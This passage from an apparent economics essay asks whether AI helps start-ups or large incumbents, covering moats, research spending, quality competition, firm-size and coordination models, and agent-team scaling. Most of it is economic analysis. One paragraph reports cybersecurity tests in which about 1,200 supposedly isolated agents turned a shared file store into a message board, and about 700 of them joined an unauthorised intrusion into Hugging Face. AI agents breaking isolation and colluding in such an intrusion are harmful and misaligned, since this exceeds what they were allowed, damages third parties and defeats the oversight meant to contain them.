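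If AI did make the smaller staff possible, Block is unlikely to keep the benefit to itself. In August Dorsey said that other businesses could copy Block's approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Block has since begun selling its internal AI tools to other companies through a platform called Builderlab. As Carr's account would suggest, one firm's way of working is becoming a product that its rivals can buy.

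### Whether code was ever a moat

Block could perhaps shrink safely because its code was not what kept rivals out. *Don't call it a moat* makes this claim about software in general. The shortage of people who could write good software limited execution, meaning how well a firm carries out its work, but was mistaken for a barrier to entry. Moats, or protections against rivals, set the most a firm can earn, and execution determines how close it gets. The essay's example is Google Search, which it considers poorly executed but superbly protected by data, brand, scale and network effects (a service's growing value to each user as others join). AI has eased the limit on execution and left such protections in place.

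Offshoring to India gave companies cheap programming long before AI did. A founder asked the essay's author why it had not killed the software industry. If code had been the industry's main protection, offshoring should have done more damage. The essay does not rely on this argument, because its author thinks outsourcing was a poor substitute that was hard to manage, gave bad results and did nothing for the best engineers. The episode is therefore weak evidence for either side.

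*On Software and Moats* offers more direct evidence from a small experiment. Its author spent about a weekend building a replacement for Granola, an app that takes notes in meetings, and now uses the replacement every day. The author still concludes that Granola has some interesting moats, so copying the program did not reproduce everything that protects the business.

The disagreement is partly about the word "moat". In investors' broad sense, a shortage of good engineers was a moat for as long as it lasted. O'Toole, who maintains the database rqlite, described its source code in those terms. A firm that depended on the shortage loses just as much when it ends, even if the shortage is called "execution" instead.

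The effect on each firm may depend on what else protects it. a16z argues that network effects survive even if software is free. City AM's *Why network effects, taste, and rails are the new software moats* makes a similar case for payment systems and medical workflows, where regulation and the consequences of failure deter customers from building their own. Block has both kinds of protection, because people send money through the app their friends use and a payments company must satisfy regulators. A firm that sells only application software may have neither. *Don't call it a moat* accepts that such firms will come to resemble service businesses, which are easy to start and hard to tell apart. Losing a "temporary" scarcity could therefore change their position almost completely.

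### The transition is the weak point

The contest formula does not account for past shares. If two firms are equal, r = 1 and one of them becomes five times as productive, its share rises from 50% to 83%. When its rival catches up, both return to 50% immediately. Real customers have switching costs, and a firm that has won them can spend the extra revenue on a brand, a sales force or lower prices before its rival catches up.

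Carr allowed for this, saying that Wal-Mart and Dell had turned temporary technological leads into lasting positions through scale and brand recognition. He treated them as exceptions, but a few exceptions can decide who leads an industry. AI makes such exceptions more likely as long as some firms use it much better than others and the models keep improving, because each new version gives firms something else to learn before their rivals do. The view that a common tool changes little is therefore a safer guide to where an industry settles than to which firms will be leading it by then.

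## The case that AI strengthens large firms

An AI tool that costs every firm the same can be worth more to a large one. If an agent finds a way to cut the cost of serving each customer by $1 a year, a firm with ten million customers saves $10 million and a firm with one million saves $1 million. The argument that AI will widen the largest firms' lead starts from such differences, so it does not assume that those firms have better models or more skilful staff.

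### Research pays more at a firm with more sales

A large firm has an advantage in research because it can spread the cost over more sales. Matt Clancy, in *Big firms have different incentives*, illustrates this with car makers. A firm that expects to sell 10,000 cars would pay up to $10,000 to invent a process that saves $1 a car, while one that expects to sell a million would pay up to $1 million. *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) showed that this advantage is consistent with the long-known finding that, within an industry, larger firms do more research and development but get less out of each dollar. Many economists had concluded from that finding that size was no advantage in research.

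A simple formula shows what cheaper research does to this advantage. Suppose a firm sells q million copies of its product and does r units of research, each costing p million dollars. Research raises what the firm earns on each copy by 2√r dollars, so it takes four times as much research to double the gain. The net profit from research, in millions of dollars, is

2q√r − pr

The firm adds research until another unit would bring in no more than it costs, which happens when q/√r = p, or r = q²/p². The research is then worth 2q²/p and costs q²/p, which leaves a net profit of q²/p. The table compares two firms before and after AI cuts p from 1 to 0.2.

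| Case | Research done | Spending on research | Gain per copy | Net profit from research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 10 million copies | 100 units | $100 million | $20 | $100 million |
| Before AI, 1 million copies | 1 unit | $1 million | $2 | $1 million |
| Research five times cheaper, 10 million copies | 2,500 units | $500 million | $100 | $500 million |
| Research five times cheaper, 1 million copies | 25 units | $5 million | $10 | $5 million |

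The large firm's net profit from research is 100 times the small firm's in both cases, but the difference grows from $99 million to $495 million. Total spending on research rises from $101 million to $505 million because research becomes so cheap that both firms do 25 times as much. The formula also accounts for the old puzzle. The large firm does 100 times as much research as the small one and gains only ten times as much per copy, but it applies each improvement to ten times as many copies, so a dollar of research returns $2 at both firms.

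The growing difference matters if the large firm can use it against the small one. If the gain per copy comes from lower costs, the large firm's cost advantage grows from $18 to $90 a copy, and it can cut its price accordingly. But cheaper research can also lead small firms to start doing research. If setting up a research team costs $3 million, a small firm would not do it to earn $1 million but would to earn $5 million. The formula also sets no limit on the difference, but if customers care less and less about further improvements, the difference eventually stops growing, as in the case for erosion.

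The firm in this example profits from research only through sales it already has. In a companion paper, *Firm size and the nature of innovation within industries* (1996), Cohen and Klepper argue that this is truer of process innovations, meaning better ways of making an existing product, than of new products. A process innovation is harder to sell to other firms than a new product and leads to less growth. An entrant with a new product can win customers it didn't have when it did the research, so the advantage of size should be greatest in improving products that already sell widely.

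Evidence for the theory is mixed. If it is right, larger firms should devote a larger share of their innovation to processes. Koo and Cozzarin (2021) tested this in *Do Large Firms Pursue More Process Innovation?*, using 5,077 responses by Canadian manufacturers to compulsory surveys in 2009 and 2012. The prediction held for all manufacturers together but received only weak support within individual industries, where Cohen and Klepper had expected to see it. Koo and Cozzarin suggest that firms may now have more product lines than they used to, so each line has less output over which to spread a cost. Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987) had already noted in *Firm Size and R&D Intensity* that the argument concerns the volume of a product line, not the size of the whole firm. A company with a dozen messaging apps can spread the cost of improving one app only over that app's users.

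### Competition on quality can keep a market concentrated

When every firm faces the same fixed cost of entry, lowering that cost lets more firms in. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) examines markets where firms choose part of their sunk costs, which are costs they cannot recover if they leave. Technology determines some of these, such as the cost of the smallest workable factory. Others, such as advertising and research, are "endogenous" because each firm decides how much to spend to make customers willing to pay more. If customers reward quality, firms may put the money they save on engineering into better products, which newcomers then have to match.

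Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out the mathematics. Customers spend a fixed total, S, and N firms of equal quality each make a gross profit of S/N². To offer a product of quality u, where 1 is the basic level, a firm must spend

F(u) = ε + (a/γ) × (u^γ − 1)

Here ε is the cost of entering with a basic product, and a is the price of the work that raises quality. The exponent γ, which is greater than 1, measures how fast the returns to that work diminish. Each firm raises its quality until a further improvement would cost more than it brings in, and new firms enter until gross profit only just covers F. Combining the two conditions gives

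N + 1/N − 2 = (γ/2) × [1 − (ε − a/γ)/F]

As the market grows, firms spend more on quality, F rises and the fraction at the end shrinks towards zero. The number of firms then approaches the solution of N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2. If γ is 5, that is about 4.3 firms, each with a market share of about 23%. This is Sutton's lower-bound result: where spending on quality wins customers, concentration stays above a positive minimum however large the market becomes.

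Neither ε nor a appears in the limit, so cheaper engineering does not change it. If AI divides both costs by the same number, the number of firms changes as it would if the size of the market were multiplied by that number. The table uses S = $100 million and γ = 5. Before AI, ε is $4 million and a is $20 million.

| Case | Customers ignore extra quality | Customers reward extra quality |
|---|---|---|
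| Before AI | 5 firms, each spending $4 million | 4 firms, each spending $5.6 million |
| Entry and quality both 16 times cheaper | 20 firms, each spending $0.25 million | 4 firms, each spending $5.6 million |
| Only entry 16 times cheaper | 20 firms, each spending $0.25 million | 20 firms, each spending $0.25 million |

If AI lowers the cost of both entry and quality, and customers reward quality, the market still supports only four firms. Each spends as much as before, and its product is 74% better on the model's scale. If AI makes only the basic product cheaper, the market splits among more firms, whose shares are too small to justify buying extra quality at the old price.

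So far, the AI-written Photoshop clone looks more like the last row, because it gained the visible features quickly but progressed much more slowly towards being ready for professional use. If agents became as good at the remaining work as they are at building the first version, software would move towards the row above. Lower coding costs could therefore bring in many small firms at first and let a few heavy spenders push them out later.

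Sutton's result has exceptions. If customers soon stop responding to better quality, γ is high and the minimum level of concentration is low. At γ = 50, there is room for about 27 firms even in a very large market. A market can also consist of many separate niches, where research for one product helps little with another and customers do not see the products as substitutes. A firm that outspends its rivals on software for hair salons then wins salons but not dentists, so the industry can spend heavily on research and still have many firms.

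AI may make it easier for one firm to compete in many specialised markets. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that agents trained for one field may do well in another, and that they could make it cheaper for a firm to maintain unrelated capabilities. They cite a model in which, once these costs fall far enough, an economy of many specialised firms suddenly becomes one with a few large firms active in many industries. They add that large firms need not have market power and that market power need not harm consumers.

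Sheldon gives a plausible example of this in genetically modified crops. Many small start-ups did basic research in the 1980s. In the 1990s, tailoring crops came to require genes, methods for inserting them and high-quality seed lines, and large companies bought the start-ups to combine all three. From 1998, six firms accounted for over 80% of trials of such crops for release in the United States. Sheldon offers this as an illustration, not a test, and Sutton's own case studies in the 1991 book were of food manufacturers, so applying the theory to software extends it beyond these cases.

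The theory also predicts how many firms survive but not which ones, so an entrant with enough money could be among the four. The survivors don't necessarily earn excess profits either. In the example, each firm spends $5.6 million of its $6.25 million gross profit to pay for its product. In *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, Ford and Stern (2011) calculated how market growth affects customers in Sutton's model. Once firms begin to compete on quality, their number slowly falls and prices rise, but quality rises faster than prices, so customers get more for their money.

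### What a firm cannot rent

The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that when rivals can easily copy a product, much of the profit from it tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as distribution, customer records and reputation. This implies that if AI makes software easier to copy, firms will profit less from building it well and more from already having customers, which will often favor incumbents.

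Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, gives an example of how a firm's own records can make its use of a widely available AI tool hard to match. In 2025 the consulting and accounting firm KPMG connected an AI assistant from the software company SAP to its records of moving clients from one system to another. SAP sells the same assistant to KPMG's competitors, but they cannot buy these records, which included 200,000 pages of internal documentation. Much of the work was deciding which of three million documents were worth giving to the assistant. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day.

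These figures compare KPMG with its own earlier performance, not with its rivals. Other large consultancies also have archives and may get similar results from them. A new firm has no archive, so having one probably gives an established firm more of an advantage over entrants than over other established firms.

AI agents may also let a large firm learn faster. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents generate data as they work, the firm uses the data to improve them, and every agent receives the improvement. People are slower to pass on what they learn and can't put all of it into words. Suppose each agent learns one useful thing a day and the firm copies it to all the others. Each agent then gains 100 lessons a day in a firm with 100 agents, and 10,000 in a firm with 10,000. The larger firm has a hundred times as many agents, and each of them also learns a hundred times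 as fast.

In practice, agents would often learn the same thing twice, which would make the advantage smaller. Hadfield and Koh expect returns to diminish more slowly than when firms use data for prediction, but they are raising questions for economists, not reporting measurements. Copying also spreads mistakes, and they warn that identical agents may all go wrong at once. When a firm rents its agents, the supplier may do the learning. If the supplier builds the improvements into its next model, smaller customers get them too.

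### Money in place of staff

Firms used to turn money into software mainly by hiring engineers, which is slow. A firm with enough money can start a thousand AI agents in an afternoon. If computing replaces much of engineers' work, a firm's budget could matter more than the size of its staff ever did.

Start-ups already seem to be spending on AI instead of staff. Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, writes that AI-native firms, meaning those built around AI from the start, are growing at record speed with fewer and fewer employees. Walker adds that they spend as much as ever or more, because the cost of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI suppliers usually charge, is replacing payroll. Walker works at Carta, which keeps share records for private companies, but the note is brief, gives no amounts and draws on an investor's slides.

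How much AI spending favors richer firms depends on the amount spent per engineer. Suppose a start-up has 20 engineers who each cost $200,000 a year, or $4 million in total. If it spends $500 a month per engineer on AI, the annual bill is $120,000, or 3% of payroll, and a richer rival has little advantage. At $10,000 a month per engineer, the bill is $2.4 million, or 60% of payroll, and the start-up may have to choose between agents and people, while a rival with a hundred times its revenue would not.

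The main objection to this argument is that firms can rent AI by the task, with little capital and at falling prices. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that its index of language model prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, which is close to the fivefold fall in the research example. Over the same period, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, and a model that offers the best performance for its price now keeps that position for only a few months. Open models, which anyone can download and run, have lowered entry costs further and put pressure on the leading suppliers' prices.

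A lower price per token does not guarantee a lower bill, however. The OECD notes that agents use far more tokens per task than earlier ways of using AI, so using AI may become more expensive overall. If the price per token falls to a fifth of its old level, a firm that uses ten times as many tokens pays twice as much, and one that uses a hundred times as many pays 20 times as much. The bill for the start-up in the example could rise from the first figure to the second even as tokens got cheaper.

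A firm doesn't need sales to pay for computing, though. A start-up that raises $100 million from an investor can begin spending it on agents at once, whereas recruiting 500 engineers might have taken years. Replacing staff with computing therefore favours firms with money, including some entrants.

Start-ups' access to AI may matter more than its price. The OECD reports that three companies had 74% of the world market for cloud computing in 2023 and that Nvidia had 90% of the market for the graphics chips that run AI. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Some of these firms compete for software customers with the start-ups that rent from them. They can favour their own products or bundle AI with those products, and the OECD warns that suppliers may offer their most capable models only to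 selected firms. Open models that are good enough for the job give start-ups some protection.

The other arguments for large firms still hold when models are cheap. In the research and quality examples, engineering became cheaper by the same proportion for every firm, and the large firms kept their lead.

### What data on firms show

The best-known evidence that larger firms gain more from AI covers the years before chatbots. In a 2024 study, Tania Babina and co-authors used employees' résumés to measure how much American firms invested in AI during the 2010s. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales and employment, mainly because they introduced new products. This growth occurred mostly at larger firms, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

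Investing in AI then usually meant hiring specialists to build models for a firm's own data, which favoured employers who had the data and could attract the specialists. A firm that rents a coding agent needs neither, so the results may not apply to it. In a later review, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (2026), Babina stresses that conclusions can differ depending on whether the data cover inventing AI or using it, and building it in-house or buying it.

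An OECD paper, *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), finds different results for firms that use AI and firms that develop it. Firms that adopted non-generative AI (AI that doesn't produce text, images or code) did not gain significantly more market power. But patenting AI was associated with faster growth in markups, meaning prices relative to the cost of producing one more unit. The link was strongest in information and communication technology, where AI is part of what firms sell. Sales also tended to be more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated.

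A software company may both use AI and develop it, for example by renting an agent to write code while selling AI features of its own. The OECD's results suggest that developing AI increases market power more than using it does. These results are correlations, however, and firms whose markups are already rising may simply have more to spend on patents. The paper's evidence on generative AI, which includes coding agents, is less direct. It describes how exposed different firms are to the technology and suggests opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms with stronger existing capabilities.

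Larger firms use AI more. The OECD (2026) reports that 52.0% of large firms used it in 2025, compared with 20.2% of all firms. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, which covers 15 countries, finds that the industries in which large firms operate do not explain the difference. Firms that use AI also tend to be more productive, but part of their lead reflects better-educated staff and other technology. This pattern is consistent with AI being worth more to firms with complementary assets, but it also means some of these firms would have been ahead without AI.

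Large firms can also acquire AI technology by buying start-ups. *Competition in the age of AI* describes an active market in AI start-ups, with plenty of venture capital, and finds that large incumbents frequently acquire them. The number of new firms can therefore rise while incumbents' share of sales holds steady, because incumbents buy some of their most successful challengers.

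## Whether AI lowers the most productive size of a firm

Even if larger firms can spread every improvement over more customers and rent as many agents as they like, they stop growing at some point because the work inside a firm becomes harder to organise as the firm gets bigger. The best firm size is the number of workers at which output per worker is highest. Beyond that size, the extra difficulty of organising the work outweighs the gains from dividing it more finely.

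Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one giant firm does not employ everyone. He answered that a firm does a job itself as long as directing its own staff costs less than finding, contracting with and checking an outside supplier. In 1978, Robert Lucas attributed the limit on a firm's size to its manager, whose talent has less effect when spread over more people. Better managers therefore run larger firms, but no manager runs the whole economy. Luis Garicano showed in 2000 how a hierarchy relaxes this limit. Workers solve the common problems themselves and pass only the rare ones upwards, so a few experts can serve a large staff.

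AI could make outside suppliers cheaper to deal with, which by Coase's reasoning favours small firms. It could also help a manager oversee more people, which by Lucas's reasoning favours large ones. Three theoretical models from 2026 differ on which effect is stronger.

### Competence and coordination

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, separate two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at the tasks themselves, such as coding or writing, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination is skill at working with others, and it governs how output grows as a firm adds workers. Their worked example uses the formula

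output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

Here m is the firm's size, counting both people and copies of an AI model. L is the firm's competence, and c is its workers' average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which is large at first and then levels off. If c is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the firm grows, because each worker has more colleagues to keep up with.

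Adding a worker raises output per worker by a proportion of roughly 1.75/(1 + m)² through the division of work, and lowers it by roughly (1 − c)/(1 + m) through poorer coordination. Output per worker peaks where the two are equal, which gives

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

At a coordination of 0.75, this is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or 6 workers. The table uses L = 1 and includes a firm of 2,000 workers for comparison.

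| Coordination, c | Best size | Output per worker at best size | Output per worker in a firm of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.78 | about 7 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 1.05 | no limit | rises without limit | 8.4 |

Competence does not appear in the formula for best size. If AI made every worker five times as competent, both output columns would rise fivefold, but the best sizes would not change. In a large firm, total output grows roughly in line with m^c, so competence (L) and coordination (c) correspond to A and b in the earlier formula, Q = A × N^b. A common gain in competence therefore leaves the ratio between two firms' outputs unchanged, while better coordination raises the larger firm's output relative to the smaller one's. A firm of 2,000 produces 35 times as much as a firm of 20 at a coordination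 of 0.75, and 95 times as much at 0.97.

A large firm also loses most of its disadvantage well before c reaches 1. When c is 0.75, the firm of 2,000 produces less than a third as much per worker as the firm of six. When c is 0.97, its output per worker is only 7% below the best possible.

The sizes themselves mean little. Imas and colleagues call the formula a little "ad hoc", and it leaves out a firm's internal structure. A company of 2,000 can divide itself into 300 small teams, so a best size of six or seven looks more like the size of a team than of a company. The direction of the effect still carries over to companies, as does the steep rise in the best size as c approaches 1.

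### Smaller firms first, then one very large one

More competent AI can shrink firms even though competence has no direct effect on their most productive size. Suppose a firm's people have a coordination of 0.78 and AI agents have 0.60. As the agents become more competent, the firm replaces half of its people with them. Average coordination falls to 0.69, and the most productive size drops from about seven members to between four and five, about two of whom are people.

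A firm can still need people after AI outperforms the average person, because a team can combine different strengths. In the example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. The weaker skill limits the product, so each has a competence of only 1.8 alone, but a team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. That team can still outperform an AI model that beats most individuals. People who are poor at both tasks can also be valuable if they coordinate well. Adding one such person with a coordination of 0.97 to a team of six raises the team's average coordination to 0.78 and its most productive size to seven.

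Once AI agents' coordination passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, so it has lower unit costs. If output grows with size to the power 1.1, for example, ten equal firms spend 23% more than one firm to produce the same total. Imas and colleagues give reasons why coordination might pass 1. People have limited attention, lose detail when they hand work over, and have their own careers to consider, whereas copies of one model can pass on their complete working state and pursue the same objective.

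A firm can use this advantage only if it can sell what it produces. In what the paper calls a deep market, buyers take almost any quantity without the price falling much, and one giant AI-run firm supplies nearly everything. In a niche market, buyers soon have enough, so a firm cannot grow large enough for its coordination to matter much, and firms with only human workers survive beside firms that mix people and AI.

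If coordination keeps improving, the giant firm shrinks again. Each agent's output grows faster than the firm's sales, so the firm keeps the same share of the market with fewer people and agents.

The giant firm need not be one of today's incumbents, and like every firm in the model, it earns no excess profit. Anyone can rent AI at the same price, and an entrant can offer to take over the whole industry if it can serve customers better. The model has no switching costs or customer records that would protect existing firms. Imas and colleagues present these outcomes as scenarios based on their assumptions, not forecasts, and name regulation, limited capacity and competition among AI suppliers as likely obstacles to a single giant firm.

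### How fast knowledge goes out of date

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) expect the outcome to differ between industries. They founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for AI agents in businesses, and declare this interest on the first page.

Their argument begins with the cost of connecting programs from separate suppliers. If each of 100 programs needs its own link to every other, somebody has to maintain 4,950 links. With a shared standard, such as the Model Context Protocol, which lets AI models use outside tools, each program needs only one link, or 100 in all. A company could then assemble its software from many small specialists, and AI agents could repair the links when a program changed.

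Checking the combined result could bring the cost back. For a task that involves k suppliers, and leaving out two scaling constants, the cost of checking is

k^g + q × k²

The first term is the cost of testing each supplier's work separately, and g is below 1 if firms can reuse those tests. The second is the cost of checking that the suppliers' work agrees, and q measures how much agreement the task requires. If g is 0.5 and q is zero, doubling the number of suppliers from 10 to 20 raises the total cost from 3.2 to 4.5. If q is 0.1 instead, the total rises from 13 to 44. Klein and Wieczorek therefore do not expect work on bank ledgers or safety-critical control systems to be split among many suppliers.

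AI also helps large hierarchies. If managers at each level pass on 90% of what they hear, 66% of the information gets through four levels. If AI raises the figure to 97%, 89% gets through. Klein and Wieczorek accept that this favours larger firms where knowledge is stable, as in logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing. They expect AI to favour smaller firms in medicine, law, compliance and software engineering, where methods and rules soon go out of date. An outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients, while a firm that does everything itself bears that cost in every field.

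Suppose a firm's department spends $1 million a year keeping up with one field, and using an outside supplier would require $300,000 a year for contracts and checks. A supplier with 100 clients can cover the same $1 million by charging each client $10,000. Buying would then cost the firm $310,000, so it should close its department. If the field changed a fifth as fast, the department would cost $200,000 and buying would cost $302,000, so the firm should keep the department.

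If AI cut all of these costs by the same proportion, neither decision would change. The prediction of smaller firms therefore depends on AI reducing the cost of using outside suppliers faster than the cost of keeping up internally. Klein and Wieczorek argue that it will, partly because specialists can update their products without waiting for the rest of a large system. But their evidence is anecdotal, and they leave testing to later work.

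They expect a few massive companies to run the shared layer that connects the specialists in these industries, while firms that do both the specialist work and the connecting lose ground. The typical firm could become smaller while concentration rose.

### Decisions that still need a person

AI may let a manager supervise more people, but not an unlimited number. Farach (2026) studies this limit in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*. Farach works at Microsoft but writes in a personal capacity. In the first version, from February, AI could widen a manager's span (the number of people one manager can supervise) without limit. The September version adds decisions that AI cannot take over. In a newsroom, for instance, AI can write up the everyday news, but the editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story.

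Each subordinate takes up a fraction of the manager's time,

time per subordinate = f + (0.3 − f)/(1 + K)

K is the amount of AI the firm uses for coordination, in arbitrary units, and f is the fraction that goes to decisions only a person can make. The 0.3 is Farach's illustrative starting value. The manager's span is 1 divided by the time per subordinate.

| AI used for coordination, K | Span if f = 0 | Span if f = 0.06 |
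|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 37 | 12 |
| 100 | 337 | 16 |
| Ever more | no limit | approaches 16.7 |

By Farach's approximation, a company with 2,000 workers needs about 860 managers at the start. If f is 0.06, it will always need at least 128, however good AI becomes at routine coordination. If f is zero, the number falls towards zero as AI improves. A firm with limited spans can still grow by hiring more managers, but this keeps growth expensive.

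Software firms may have a lower f than most firms. A decision counts towards f only if the firm cannot cheaply try the alternatives before committing to one. A firm whose agents can build two versions of a feature in a day can test both and keep the better one, whereas a manufacturer cannot afford to build two factories to compare sites. Some software decisions, such as which customers to serve, remain hard to test in advance.

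Farach cites a benchmark of such decisions in software and research projects. AI models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% of the time when it would emerge after substantial further work. These results make a positive f plausible, but they do not measure f, which Farach assumes. Training improved the models' scores, so the limit may not be permanent.

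If people can direct only a few AI agents each, a large staff is an advantage again. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks a person can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. With ten each, an incumbent's 2,000 engineers could direct 20,000 agents and an entrant's 20 engineers could direct 200, the same hundred-to-one ratio as before AI. The figure is Davenport's opinion, offered in support of outlawing large swarms of agents. Farach also cautions that supervising agents may not take up attention the way supervising people does.

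### The claim that AI repeals Brooks's law

The best-known statement of the limit on size in software is Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Casado and Nagaraj (2026), in *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, claim that because of AI it no longer holds. Abhishek Nagaraj is a professor at Berkeley's business school. Martin Casado is a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in technology companies and so benefits if people believe that money now turns directly into output.

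Casado and Nagaraj argue that AI developers improve their models by adding data and computing power rather than engineers who then have to coordinate, so a small team can spend a lot of money quickly and get results. As evidence, they report internal data in which the larger AI companies have nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other software and technology companies.

Revenue per employee is a poor measure of coordination, however. It rises whenever a firm buys computing instead of hiring, even if its staff work together no better than before. It also leaves out the cost of that computing. Casado and Nagaraj themselves write that Brooks's observation applies to traditional software, and that developing AI is different. A team that stays small avoids the problem Brooks described, so its results don't show that a large team would work any better.

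For software in general, the claim would need a different kind of evidence. Firms now add agents to projects where they once added people, so the evidence would have to show how much more a team of agents achieves as it grows.

### What happens as teams of agents grow

Part of Brooks's argument does not apply to agents. New engineers take up their colleagues' time while they learn, but a new copy of a model starts with the same general skills as the others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes an analysis by Toby Ord in which four agents matched the performance of one agent while using half as many tokens each. Because the four agents run at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time. Adding agents can therefore speed up a project, whereas Brooks observed the opposite with people.

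The four agents were faster but together used twice as many tokens as the single agent. Ord also found that a team with ten times as many agents performs only as well as one agent with three to five times the tokens. This corresponds to an exponent of 0.48 to 0.68, where 1 would mean no loss from working together. If the pattern held for larger teams, a hundred times as many agents would perform only as well as one agent with 9 to 23 times the tokens.

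At an exponent of 0.5, finishing a task in a tenth of the time takes 100 agents and ten times the tokens. A firm with a large budget can afford this more often than a start-up can. Imas and colleagues treat Ord's exponent as an estimate of how AI firms' output grows with size, but point out that it probably understates the value of agent teams because it doesn't account for speed. With this exponent, their formula for the best size gives between two and five copies. By this measure, agents are still far from the threshold at which a giant firm would take over.

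A different experiment found even weaker returns. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave teams of 1 to 30 agents the same questions and let them revise their answers after seeing one another's. They then calculated how many independent agents the team was worth:

effective team size = N / [1 + (N − 1)s]

N is the number of agents, and s measures how much their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If s is 0.5, two agents count as 1.3 independent ones, thirty count as 1.9, and no number counts as more than 2.

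On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 agents that saw each other's answers gave only as much variety as 1.8 independent agents. When they revised their answers without seeing relevant work from the others, the figure was about 6. On difficult multiple-choice questions, it was about 1.2. Individual agents did learn from the exchange, and more switched from wrong answers to right ones than the reverse. But agents that only reconsidered their own answers improved about as much, so most of the benefit came from reconsidering. Only mixing different families of models reduced the overlap enough to raise the limit on variety.

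These results concern agents that all answer the same question, whereas engineers in a software firm divide up a project. Most of the models were also small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, far below the strongest systems of late 2026. The experiment is more informative about checking work, since a firm that asks 30 copies of one model to review a program may learn little more than it would from one copy. An entrant can rent two or three different models as easily as an incumbent can, so a large firm has little advantage in solving this problem.

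Larger experiments show that swarms of agents can solve difficult problems but are hard to direct. Davenport mentions that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a long-standing mathematical problem. But according to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. OpenAI's researchers have found that agents trained together easily end up working separately instead of dividing the task.

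Agents can also coordinate for the wrong purpose. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared store of files and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the agents would be graded, and about 700 agents joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination, although few human teams could have organised themselves on that scale in the same time. A firm benefits from this ability only if the agents use it for the firm's work.

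Opinion is divided on how soon coordination between AI agents will improve. Mollick (2026) writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he once expected people to design groups of agents as carefully as they build companies, but now thinks AI can learn to organise the work itself. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large swarms will bring dramatic gains. Mollick's new view matters for firm size because, if AI learns to organise work as it learned to code, coordination could improve with each new model without any firm having to invent a better way to manage agents.

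The measurements so far show that Brooks's law still partly holds for AI agents. Spending on agents can speed up work more than spending on newly hired engineers could, but each additional agent still contributes less than the one before.

### Observations that would separate the models

Imas and colleagues propose the most direct test of their theory. Researchers would give each copy of an AI model the same amount of computing, add more copies, and measure how output grows, then repeat this with each new generation. If models became much more competent while the exponent on the number of copies stayed between 0.5 and 0.7, there would be no reason under their theory to expect giant firms. An exponent close to 1 would be a warning, because small improvements in coordination then have large effects. In their example, the most productive size rises from 57 at a coordination of 0.97 to 174 at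 0.99.

Their model and Klein and Wieczorek's can predict different outcomes in software, where knowledge changes quickly and demand for widely used business programs is deep. If agents' coordination passed 1, Imas and colleagues would expect one very large firm to take over such a market, while Klein and Wieczorek would still expect many specialists as long as checking their combined work stayed cheap. In a small market with stable knowledge, such as software for running cemeteries, Imas and colleagues would expect small firms to survive because demand is limited, while Klein and Wieczorek would expect them to tend to merge because knowledge changes slowly.

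Researchers could test for Farach's limit by recording how long managers spend on consequential decisions for each subordinate as AI takes over routine coordination. If that time stays constant, the number of subordinates per manager should rise for a while and then level off. If the time keeps falling, the number should keep rising, and large firms would lose one of the disadvantages of their size.

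A fall in headcount is compatible with all three models, so counting employees would not show which one is right. Firms might be replacing people with agents, buying from specialists what they used to do themselves, or managing with fewer supervisors. To distinguish these, researchers need to know how much each firm spends on wages, AI and outside suppliers. A start-up with 20 employees and 2,000 agents has a small headcount, but by the measure that Imas and colleagues use, it is larger than an incumbent with 1,000 employees and no agents.

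## What has happened to start-ups and their rivals since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists have used that date to study how generative AI changes start-ups. Most compare firms, industries or places that had more use for the technology with those that had less, before and after the release. Their results suggest that AI has made start-ups somewhat smaller and more numerous. These studies do not measure whether start-ups have taken business from incumbents, and share prices, company results and contests between individual products give only indirect evidence.

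### Smaller teams

Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, studied American start-ups that first raised venture capital or went through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises young companies, between 2020 and 2024. AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees than other start-ups of the same age and industry. Investors valued AI-native firms and the others about equally, so the AI-native firms were worth about a third more per employee. Engineers made up a 13% greater share of their staff, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower.

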